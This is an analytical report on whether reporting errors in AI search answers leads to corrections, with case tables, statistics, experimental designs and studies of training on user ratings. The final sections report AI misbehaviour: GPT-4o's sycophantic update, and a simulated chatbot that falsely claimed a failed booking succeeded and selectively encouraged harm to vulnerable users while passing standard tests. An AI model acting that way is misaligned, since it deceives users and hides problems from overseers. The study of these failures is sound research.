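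This method would be harder to use for an error like the one the Lullaby Trust found. An Overview said the charity, which advises on safe sleep for babies, had worked with a company called Purflo on a baby bed. The charity never had, and it couldn't find the claim anywhere online. It could publish a page denying the partnership, but no organisation can publish denials of everything a model might invent about it.

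The Munich publishers also got a false statement replaced with a true one, and the judgment doesn't mention any press coverage before the change, though they did have lawyers. The two clearest cases of such a replacement had no known publicity, whereas newspapers and broadcasters mostly got answers suppressed. Two cases are too few to support a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that press attention produces the best corrections just because it produces fast ones.

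### The cases side by side

The last column shows which of the five tests of a correction each case met: exact query (1), right answer (2), rephrased queries (3), lasting repair (4) and other products (5). Unless noted otherwise, it includes only results that someone has reported checking.

| Case | Who reported it, and how | Time until change | What changed | What remained or came back | Tests met |
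|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | Users, on social media, May 2024 | Under a month | Less forum content in Overviews | Glue advice in June 2024, citing news coverage | None confirmed |
| Apple's news summaries | BBC, by complaint and news story, December 2024 | 34 days | Apple withdrew the whole category | Summaries for other kinds of app | 1 |
| Types of MS | MS Society, by publishing a web page, by May 2025 | Unknown | Overview became correct | Unknown | 1, 2 |
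| Liver tests | Charities, by a report to Google, May or July 2025; the Guardian, 2 January 2026 | 5 to 8 months; 9 days | No Overview for two queries | Overviews for two rewordings, at least at first; AI Mode | 1 |
| Cancer and mental health | Some by the charities' report; the Guardian, 2 January 2026 | No change reported by 11 January | Nothing known | The criticised Overviews | None |
| "Disregard" | Users on X and the press, 22 May 2026 | Same day | Overview switched off, then cause repaired | Nothing known | 1; also 2 and 3, if Google's account is right |
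| Race of a doctor | Users on X, July 2026 | Reply within a day, no dated change | Unknown | Unknown | None confirmed |
| "Alone with an African" | Reddit user, then Futurism, August 2026 | No dated change | Google promised improvements | Unknown | None confirmed |
| Munich publishers | Lawyers, by letter and form, 2 February 2026 | Between 8 and 115 days | Overview warned against the mix-up | Unknown | 1, 2 |
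| Wolf River Electric | The company, by lawsuit, March 2025 | "Quickly", according to Google | Some answers, according to Google | False claim for another query in November 2025 | None confirmed |
| James Keene | Keene, by complaints from 27 May 2025 | Unknown | Google allegedly apologised | False claim about a life sentence, June 2026 | None confirmed |
| Robby Starbuck | Starbuck, by posts from December 2023 and letters in 2025 | No dated change | Nothing known | New false accusations up to October 2025 | None confirmed |
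| Ashley MacIsaac | Press coverage from December 2025 | Unknown | False summary disappeared | Unknown | 1 |

### Why six out of 13 isn't a success rate

Six of the 13 cases pass the first test. It would be a mistake to conclude that about half of all reports work.

Almost all of these cases became public because the error was funny or shocking enough to spread, or because it persisted for so long that the victim sued. Errors that spread gave the company an unusually strong motive to act, so they probably make companies look more responsive than they are. The lawsuits probably have the opposite effect, and there's no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

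The cases are also a tiny part of the errors. In a survey by the Patient Information Forum, 49% of members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their own topic in AI Overviews. The charities' report printed examples from 11 organisations, and the Guardian used only some of those. Nobody has published what happened to the other errors members saw, or how many were reported to Google.

Even the number six depends on how one counts. The liver case is one success if we count complaints that the Guardian publicised. If we count queries, Google had removed two of the four Overviews that the newspaper tested on 11 January. If we count the charities' whole report as one case, the liver tests were one item among many, and Google seems to have left several others unchanged. If success requires a correct answer, and not just the removal of a wrong one, the six drop to two, or three if "disregard"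 is included.

There is almost no evidence for the fourth test in any case, because reporters usually search again on the day something changes and then move on. In the liver case, the last dated search anyone described was Gizmodo's, two days after the Guardian reported the removal. The lawsuits cover much longer periods, but mainly because the plaintiffs kept looking for false answers. A correction that lasted a year would have given them nothing to add to their complaints.

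## Whether the report caused the change, and how to measure it

On 21 August 2023, researchers asked Microsoft's Bing Chat who was running in the state election in Hesse, Germany, and it listed two outdated candidates. On 24 August it listed the right ones. Someone who had reported the mistake on the 21st would naturally have concluded that the report had worked. But a week later the chatbot was listing outdated candidates again, and over 13 attempts it answered correctly only about a fifth of the time.

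The example from AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) shows why an error's disappearance after a report is weak evidence that the report led to a correction. The error may just not have come up that time, the web pages behind the answer may have changed, or the company may have replaced the model or become more cautious about the whole topic. To measure a report's effect, we need to know how often errors disappear without being reported.

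### How much answers change on their own

In their audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same trending query on different dates. When both searches produced an Overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of pairs, and the set of cited links was identical in only 0.24%.

Whether an Overview appeared at all was much more stable, with the two searches agreeing 95.92% of the time, but most of that agreement must come from queries that produced no Overview on either day. If the queries searched twice produced Overviews at the same 13.7% rate as the whole sample, and as many Overviews appeared as disappeared, then about 15% of Overviews were missing at the next search. By this rough estimate, one in seven Overviews reported for errors could look suppressed even if Google had done nothing.

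An AI search answer can be reworded without its facts changing. Linehan's *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)* describes a month of data on 43,000 search terms, collected by Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking such changes. The text changed between 70% of consecutive checks, and 45.5% of the cited links were new. But consecutive Overviews scored an average of 0.95 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

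That score is good evidence that the general message stays the same, but it is nearly useless for detecting the errors that people report. An Overview that dates Bob Marley's museum to 1986 would score close to 1 against one that dates it to 1987. Ahrefs also found that, in Overviews that named any people, organisations or places, only 54% of the names carried over to the next version. With that much turnover, a false claim about a small company could easily appear and disappear between versions.

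Some of this variation happens within minutes. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that called for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for users in Germany and the United States. Two answers to the same question had different first items 32% of the time. This rate didn't depend on the time between the two answers, so changes to the web can't be the main explanation. The 32% is not an error rate, because many of the questions had several good answers.

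In the same experiment, answers to questions that the researchers had written were more stable than answers to questions from existing collections, which included real conversations with chatbots. Auditors who write their own test questions could therefore underestimate how often errors disappear on their own.

The sources an engine cites also change over weeks. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) measured how much of an engine's pattern of citing pages within a website carried over from one fortnight to another. After two weeks, 47% of the pattern remained for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 29%, 14% and zero. So if a website owner corrects a page and the false answer disappears two months later, the engine may simply have stopped citing that page.

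Ordinary search results also change over time, though less. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), researchers repeated their searches after about two months. Ordinary results had the highest overlap in links, but it was only 45%. The generated answers still covered largely the same topics.

If a company has blocked a query outright, a few searches will probably reveal it, but confirming a corrected sentence takes much more work. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, sent each query three times. The feature refused about 1% of queries, and for 99.5% of them it either refused all three times or answered all three times. Because refusals are so rare, random ones would have given about 97% agreement, but a statistic that corrects for chance still came to 0.83 out of 1. Sources were far less consistent, with at most 27.2% of queries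 returning the same set all three times.

### How many clean searches it takes

Suppose an error appears in 20% of runs. The chance that one search misses it is 0.8, so a user who searches five times has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of never seeing it and could wrongly conclude that it is gone. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 searches.

Rarer errors need many more:

| Share of runs with the error | Chance that five searches all miss it | Clean searches needed to get below 5% |
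|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The arithmetic assumes that runs are independent and that the error rate stays constant during testing. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) addresses the second assumption by comparing only searches made within 24 hours of each other, so that drift over days isn't mistaken for random variation. To find out whether a repair lasted, a tester has to repeat the whole set of searches later.

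Showing that an error has become rarer is harder than showing that it was once common. A tester would need about 75 searches before the report and 75 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% of searches to 5%. Few people who complain about an answer have deliberately run any test searches before reporting it.

Random variation between runs can make reports look more effective than they are. If 1,000 queries each go wrong in 20% of runs, an auditor who searches each one once will find and report about 200 errors. Even if the company ignores the reports, only about 40 of those 200 queries will go wrong when the auditor searches them again, and the company can announce that 80% of the reported errors are gone. The auditor selected those queries because they had just gone wrong, so most of them were bound to look better next time. Auditors can avoid this bias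 by running each query again before reporting it and measuring improvement against that second result.

### Six prompts for Microsoft

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European non-profits that investigate algorithms, seem to have come closest to a proper test of whether a report caused the change. Their main study covered the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse and the Swiss federal election, all in October 2023. They collected 5,759 answers from Bing Chat. Of the 1,374 they classified, about 31% contained factual errors and another 39% evaded the question.

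In early October the researchers gave Microsoft six German prompts that had produced questionable answers. Microsoft replied that it had "corrected some of the answers". About a month later they ran the six prompts again, at least twice each, along with 14 election prompts that Microsoft had never seen.

| Subject of the shared prompt | First answers | About a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Polls in Bavaria | Misreported figures | Right in two answers |
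| A scandal about Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy prime minister | False accounts of an antisemitic leaflet | Short and right |
| Telegram channels on the Swiss elections | Four channels, three of them extremist or leaning that way | Refused three times |
| Corruption allegations against a politician | Mostly invented stories | Invented stories in two of three answers |
| Swiss candidates by canton | Wrong names, parties and cantons | Still wrong |
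| News about the Hesse election | Questionable | No result given |

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that little had changed. For the shared prompts that seems too harsh, because two of the six got right answers and the answer to another stopped sending voters to extremists. But it's hard to credit Microsoft's corrections with all of the improvement. The elections took place between the two rounds, so the polls were no longer moving and the press had covered the Aiwanger affair thoroughly. Microsoft also said it had changed Bing Chat to draw on the top search results, which could have improved many answers at once.

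Luck is a weaker explanation, at least for the polls. The researchers had earlier asked about the latest Bavarian polls 12 times and got three correct answers. At that rate, two correct answers in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The Telegram result is the most convincing sign of a deliberate repair. Bing Chat gave the same English refusal to a German question three times in a row, so the repair suppressed the answer rather than correcting it.

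The 14 prompts that the researchers didn't share with Microsoft could have shown whether reporting errors made a difference. But the write-up describes only one of them, another question about Aiwanger, which Bing Chat refused to answer. It gives no error rate for the 14 prompts before or after the report to Microsoft. Even with error rates, 14 prompts would have been too few to detect anything but a huge effect, and the researchers hadn't chosen at random which prompts to share.

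When the researchers asked Bing Chat about corruption allegations again, it repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about the chatbot's mistakes. This matters for anyone who repeats the test, because publishing the complaint had added to the web pages that the chatbot was reading.

### Later tests

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with similar strengths and weaknesses, which used 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and collected the answers in mid-July. Bing showed an AI summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the false story.

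NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft. By the end of August, when the article appeared, none of them produced a summary. Google said some of its responses had also been updated. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, said it asks users to flag answers and that it fixes them "continuously".

NPR's message quite likely caused the change at Microsoft, because random variation would rarely remove every failed summary and no others. But we don't know whether the others remained, which NPR could have checked by looking for the Bing summaries that had correctly debunked a story. If those had disappeared too, Microsoft might have cut back summaries on the whole subject, or Bing might show fewer summaries once a story is no longer news. The message also came from a national broadcaster preparing an article, so we can infer very little from this case about what a thumbs-down would have done.

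Google's updated responses are even harder to interpret. The false stories were at most about seven months old when NPR tested them, and new fact checks may have appeared between July and August. A search feature that reads the web would improve as fact checks were published, even if nobody had complained.

Companies can also dispute whether the auditor tested the right product. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots again, this time through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* reports that Google said it couldn't reproduce the answers in the Gemini app or on the website, where it blocked election questions. OpenAI didn't respond. Google's objection is fair, because an auditor who finds an error through one channel and looks for the repair in another could easily miss a real repair or see one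 that never happened.

### How far accuracy moves anyway

Repeated audits that don't send companies a list of errors to fix give a rough idea of the background trend. Oumi's is one of the cleanest because it asked the same questions twice. The number of wrong Overviews fell by two-fifths in the four months around Google's change of model. At least that share of the original errors must have disappeared, and presumably more, since some errors in the second round would have been new. Anyone who had reported a batch of the original errors in October could have claimed a lot of success by February, even if the reports had no effect.

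*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, compares two rounds of the BBC's own tests of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 362 answers to news questions from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell less, from 31% to 25%.

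Given the sample sizes, and assuming the answers were independent, the overall improvement was probably between 6 and 22 points. Accuracy may have improved by as much as 13 points or declined slightly. Nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini and Copilot, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed none. The BBC also switched from mostly paid versions to free ones, which might have made the second-round results look worse.

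These rounds don't perfectly measure what happens without reports. The BBC published its first results, with examples, in February 2025, so the companies had been told publicly about their mistakes before the second round began. Still, the BBC didn't track whether particular errors went away, and a general improvement of this size would make almost any individual complaint look more effective than it was.

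Accuracy can also get worse. NewsGuard regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they did so in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The change varied widely by chatbot. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, while the rate for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, stayed the same.

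Much of the rise came from the chatbots no longer declining to respond, which had little to do with their knowledge. EBU and BBC note that the chatbots declined 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they did respond to, the rate of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. The chatbots may have been declining the hardest questions in 2024, in which case even this increase overstates how much they got worse.

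So a false answer that someone reported in 2023 might have disappeared in 2024 because the chatbot had stopped discussing the news, and come back in 2025 because it had started again. The report would have caused neither change.

In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The apparent improvement may be due to changes in the test, since NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots instead of 10 and used different questions, which it bases on current news. Its audits show how well chatbots handle new false claims, but not whether an old error has been corrected. Checking that requires asking the same questions repeatedly. Full Fact has begun something closer to this with a benchmark. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers five leading models over ten weeks, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests,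 Full Fact benchmark finds*.

### Subtracting the background

The solution is to compare reported errors with similar errors that nobody reported. In an invented example, an auditor reports 100 errors, and two weeks later 70 of them are gone. The auditor also kept a list of 100 matched, unreported errors, and 60 of those are gone too. The estimated effect of reporting is 70% minus 60%, or 10 percentage points, rather than the 70% you would get from the reported errors alone.

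A ten-point effect is not trivial. Without reports, 40 of the 100 errors would have stayed, and reporting removed 10 of those, or a quarter. The other 60 errors would have been corrected anyway, so reporting them was unnecessary, though nobody could have known which ones they were when sending the reports.

An effect of that size is also easy to miss. With 100 errors in each group, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be zero. An auditor would need roughly 360 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while the Bing Chat study had six errors in one group and 14 in the other.

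### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would start with about 1,000 errors in AI Overviews that have a clear right answer, such as dates, opening hours and the names of office holders. Before reporting anything, researchers would run each query at least 20 times to measure how often the error appears and exclude queries that are usually answered correctly. They would then pair errors by topic, query popularity and error frequency, and randomly choose one from each pair to report.

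Choosing at random which errors to report matters because users mostly report obvious errors, which a company's own tests may well find first. The errors users report could therefore disappear faster than the ones they don't, even if nobody at the company read the reports.

Volunteers would send the reports through the ordinary thumbs-down, with a sentence explaining what was wrong and a link to the right answer. Other volunteers would run the unreported queries just as often without reporting them, because Google can learn from search traffic, and a difference in traffic could be mistaken for an effect of the reports. With a larger sample of errors, the researchers could also compare a bare thumbs-down with a detailed report, or one report with ten.

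Two weeks, three months and a year later, the researchers would test the original query, several rephrasings written in advance, and the same questions in AI Mode. People who didn't know which errors had been reported would grade each result as right, wrong or missing, so that a suppressed answer wouldn't count as a correction. The researchers would have to keep their list of errors private until the end, or their own publications could turn up as sources, as AlgorithmWatch's did.

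The hardest problem is that Google prefers broad repairs, which would also fix unreported errors. If reports led to such repairs, the two groups would improve together, and the experiment would find no effect even though reporting had worked well.

Researchers could account for this by grouping errors into families with a likely common cause, such as confusion between companies with similar names. They would report some errors in a randomly chosen half of the families and none in the other half. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of the reported errors disappear, along with 60% of the unreported errors in the same families and 45% of the errors in families with no reports. The direct effect of a report is still 10 points, but reporting also removed another 15 points of errors through broad repairs. Comparing only reported and unreported errors within the same families would miss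 those 15 points, which are more than half of the benefit. This design needs more errors, and it works only if the researchers guess the families correctly. It still would not detect the effect of a repair that improved every Overview.

It would also be unethical to leave a dangerous medical answer or a false accusation of a crime unreported for a year to see what happens. Researchers could report all such errors immediately, randomly choose which harmless errors to report, and report the others when the experiment ends. They would then learn less about the errors that matter most, which a company may handle differently.

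Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this for any AI answer feature. The work involved is probably part of the reason. Twenty runs of 1,000 queries would take 20,000 searches before the first report is sent, and Xu and colleagues say that their 40-day snapshot already took substantial engineering effort. They call for companies to offer researchers an API designed for audits, or agreements to share data. Given Google's objection to AlgorithmWatch's tests, the API would need to return the same answers that ordinary users see to be useful for this experiment.

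### What the companies could release

Google could answer the question with much less work, because it already has the reports. It would need to check a sample of reported answers again after 30 days and release each report's date, general topic and type of complaint, whether a person had read it, and whether and when anyone acted on it. The dates of model changes would help to distinguish corrections made in response to a report from those caused by a model upgrade. Google could leave out the queries, which might identify the people who typed them, but outsiders would then have to trust its judgement of which answers were right.

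Those records would still lack a comparison group. Google could create one by taking a random tenth of the reports about harmless errors and withholding them from engineers and training systems for a month. Users would lose very little, since Google doesn't promise to act on a report within a month. If the errors in the withheld reports disappeared as fast as the others, the reports weren't making a difference in that time, at least not individually.

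## Whether learning from user feedback makes answers better or worse

When someone reports that an Overview gives the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum, an engineer can look up the year and correct the answer. The company can also train a model on the report and thousands of other ratings, without anyone looking up the year. Hardly anyone objects to checking and correcting answers, but researchers disagree about training on ratings, because the model learns to produce whatever people rate highly, and people may rate a false answer highly if they don't know it's false.

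Google doesn't seem to have said whether ratings directly train the model that writes Overviews, so most of the evidence comes from chatbots, smaller question-answering systems and simulations.

### What clicks used to reveal

Older search engines learned a great deal from how people used search results, even when those people gave no explicit feedback. If many users skip the top two results for a query, open the third and stay for several minutes, that page should probably rank higher. In *NExT-Search*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that generative search has lost most of this information.

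A generative system typically gets one rating for its whole answer. A thumbs-down on the museum answer might mean that the system searched for the wrong thing, retrieved a page with the wrong year, or misread a page with the right year. These faults need different fixes, but the rating doesn't identify which one occurred.

Engineers can often recover the missing information, as NVIDIA's did by logging every step. But they have to investigate each complaint, whereas a search engine can count clicks automatically.

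Dai and colleagues perhaps slightly overstate the value of clicks. A click and a long visit suggest that a page was relevant, but someone can spend five minutes reading a persuasive hoax. Generative search has lost a lot of information about relevance but less about accuracy, because clicks never measured accuracy well.

The paper proposes letting keen users "debug" a search by editing the queries that the system sends, rating the retrieved documents and correcting the draft answer. For everyone else, a software agent would learn the user's preferences and give feedback on their behalf. A "feedback store" would let people sell their contributions. The paper doesn't test any of these ideas. Few people even press a thumbs-down button, so most would probably never debug a search. An agent that imitates a user also wouldn't be able to correct a factual error if the user didn't know the right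 answer.

More specific feedback seems to help when people provide it. Frik and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system led to better learning than feedback on its overall output, and combining several kinds worked best.

*Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested feedback on retrieval alone. Its system answered questions about Covid-19 by finding a passage on a public health website. Crowdworkers gave more than 9,000 ratings of these passages, each with a written explanation, and the researchers trained a second model on the ratings to reorder the system's top five passages. The share of questions for which the right passage came first rose from 64.8% to 66.6%. Adding the system's original training data raised it to 68.0%.

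The same ratings also improved a stronger retrieval system that the crowdworkers had never used, from 67.4% to 69.1%. This is encouraging for search companies, which replace their models often and wouldn't want to collect new feedback each time. But even careful ratings can make some answers worse. Three paid workers judged each passage directly, so nobody had to work out which stage had failed, yet the original system's accuracy on questions about the World Health Organization's pages fell from 81.2% to 77.1%.

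### Whether complaints teach a model anything

People who talk to a chatbot often complain in their next message instead of pressing a feedback button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such messages in two large public collections of conversations. LMSYS came from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat came from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In the 109 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

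Users' praise was not always trustworthy, and its value depends on who is using the product and why. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules and praised it when it did. In WildChat, praise tended to follow good prompts.

Liu and colleagues then had a newer model rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original question. For the LMSYS conversations, they compared the two rewrites using a reward model, which is software that scores answers roughly as people would. The rewrite that used the complaint scored higher in only 19% of comparisons. When the reward model could also see the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, still no better than chance.

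The researchers also trained two older models on the rewrites. The results for one of them, Vicuna, with WildChat data were:

| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long, complex questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Reward praised answers, penalise criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Rewrites of random answers, without feedback | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Rewrites of criticised answers, without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
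| Rewrites of criticised answers, with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Rewrites based on complaints helped Vicuna most on the short questions but left it worse than the unmodified model on the long ones. The other model, Mistral, improved on both tests with these rewrites, but on the long questions it improved far more with random rewrites.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a complaint often reveals a wish that the original question didn't mention. A model that learns to guess at such wishes may become worse at following instructions that were already clear. The method in the second row is the most like training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it uses only whether people were pleased or displeased. It made almost no difference to Vicuna's performance on short questions and made it slightly worse on long ones.

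### The reply from Don-Yehiya and colleagues

Perhaps the complaints were useful and the automated judges did not detect this. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using answers in which they had planted errors.

Researchers started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code. Another model made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all, each with a single error. It might reverse cause and effect, delete a crucial detail, swap one name for another or reverse a logical condition. It also wrote a short complaint about each faulty answer, as a user might. A third model, the improver, then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Because the researchers knew what each error was, they could have a judging model check whether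 each revision had fixed it.

Complaints that included the right answer raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger improver and from 49.2% to 80.8% for the smaller one. In a smaller test, complaints that said only that the answer was wrong added 3.4 percentage points for the larger improver and 10.3 for the smaller. This is the closest thing in the paper to a bare thumbs-down, and it suggests that a thumbs-down can help fix errors. But every planted complaint was true, so the improvers weren't tested on mistaken ones.

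The researchers next took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They first used a model to remove those that reflected only one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe by someone who hadn't originally asked for one. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to anyone who might ask the same question. The rest were reasonable things for a user to say but unsuitable for changing everyone's answers. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

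With the remaining complaints, the results were:

| Result on real conversations | Larger improver | Smaller improver |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint, when only that one resolved the issue | 34% | 54% |

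The improvements of 19 and 27 points partly reflect a model's ability to follow instructions. A revision counted as "resolved" if it addressed the user's complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read the complaint. If a user wrongly insisted that the museum opened in 1987, a model that replaced the right year with 1987 could count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that addressing a real complaint doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and they treat these figures as an approximation.

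The software that decided what counted as resolved is another source of uncertainty. The researchers compared its decisions with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 on the planted errors but only 0.24 on 63 real cases. The lower figure may exaggerate the disagreement a little, because kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly all cases fall into one category. Even so, the real-world percentages are much less certain than the ones for planted errors.

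The paper's most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table, which covers cases where only the revision made with the complaint had resolved the issue. For the larger improver, the judge chose that revision just 34% of the time. The judge may sometimes have been right not to choose it, since the label "resolved" was unreliable. But the judge also made many mistakes on the planted errors, where it picked the larger improver's corrected answer in only 54.6% of such cases.

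The researchers offer two explanations. One is that revisions made without a complaint focused more on tone and formatting, which the judge seemed to favour. The other is that a model has difficulty recognising a correction it couldn't have made itself. To test the second explanation, they had the larger improver judge the smaller one's revisions. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with a complaint.

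If that's right, automated testing is least reliable for the errors where user reports are most useful. A search company that uses similar models to write answers and to judge which reports improved them could discard its best reports.

This reply weakens Liu and colleagues' reward model evidence but doesn't overturn their training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether a complaint helps a model revise the answer that prompted it. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but didn't train a model. Bias in the judge also can't easily explain why the same kind of training raised scores on short questions and lowered them on long ones, unless the bias is much worse for long answers.

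*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) provides the best evidence that bulk training can work. A model often gives a better answer once it has seen the user's next message, so the method trains the model to give that better answer from the start. Models trained this way on WildChat conversations improved at following instructions and on other standard tests, without losing other abilities. So real complaints can improve a model if the training method uses their content well. But these tests don't show whether a search engine would state fewer false facts, because a model can follow an instruction and still get a date wrong.

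### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

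OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

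OpenAI believes that the changes in a ChatGPT update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Learning from user ratings was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI says that user feedback can also favour more agreeable responses. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

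OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the experts.

That trial was flawed because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just used in training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people will do well on a test that counts thumbs-ups.

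Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

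Feedback also helped to end the episode, because OpenAI was monitoring users' comments on the update along with its own internal signals. The complaints were useful when people read and interpreted them, but turning ratings into a score for the model to maximise had caused the problem.

Some people would go further than OpenAI did. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying it's "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all. Excluding it may be too strict, since other companies have used positive ratings without such an obvious failure. But OpenAI had many more safeguards than a small company would, and the update still reached everyone.

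### Answers that please and answers that are true

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that AI assistants admitted to mistakes they had not made when users questioned them, and repeated users' errors. It concluded that people's judgements were probably part of the cause, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms a mistaken belief to one that corrects it.

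*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually direct test by Meta. The company trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's messages would get a heart emoji, which users gave to about one in 1,000. It then rewarded new versions of the chatbot for messages the model rated likely to get one. In a live test, a version with a small reward got 9.7% more hearts than one with no such reward, and a version with a larger reward got 28% more. But helpfulness and safety scores fell in both, and the chatbot became noticeably more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too heavily for the reward, the chatbot learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

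The prediction model sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. This is more worrying for search, since an AI answer feature should also sometimes decline to answer, for instance when there are no good sources. If Google rewarded Overviews for pleasing people, it could undo some of the caution it added after the advice about eating rocks.

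Two simulations suggest what might happen if a company trained on ratings from people who can't tell whether an answer is true. In one, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot tried to book tickets using a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training on those ratings, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded.

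In another of their simulations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often found nothing unusual. The experiment shows that a model can find such weaknesses from ratings alone, and that average scores might not reveal this. It can't show how common the problem is among real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to have these weaknesses.

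Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a longer simulation in which very small models did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In an online shop, a model trained on the true results improved its score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. Other models learned from simulated customers' reactions. One version of the software that classified these reactions wrongly counted polite thanks as success, such as when a customer thanked the assistant for trying and then left with nothing. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night, when the models had trained on one to three such failures.

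An improved version ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict. Four of its five runs did nearly as well as the true results for two weeks, but then got worse because the model had too few examples to learn from. Search companies would face the same choice on a larger scale, between accepting vague signs of satisfaction, which will teach their models some errors, and insisting on clear verdicts, which will leave them with much less data.

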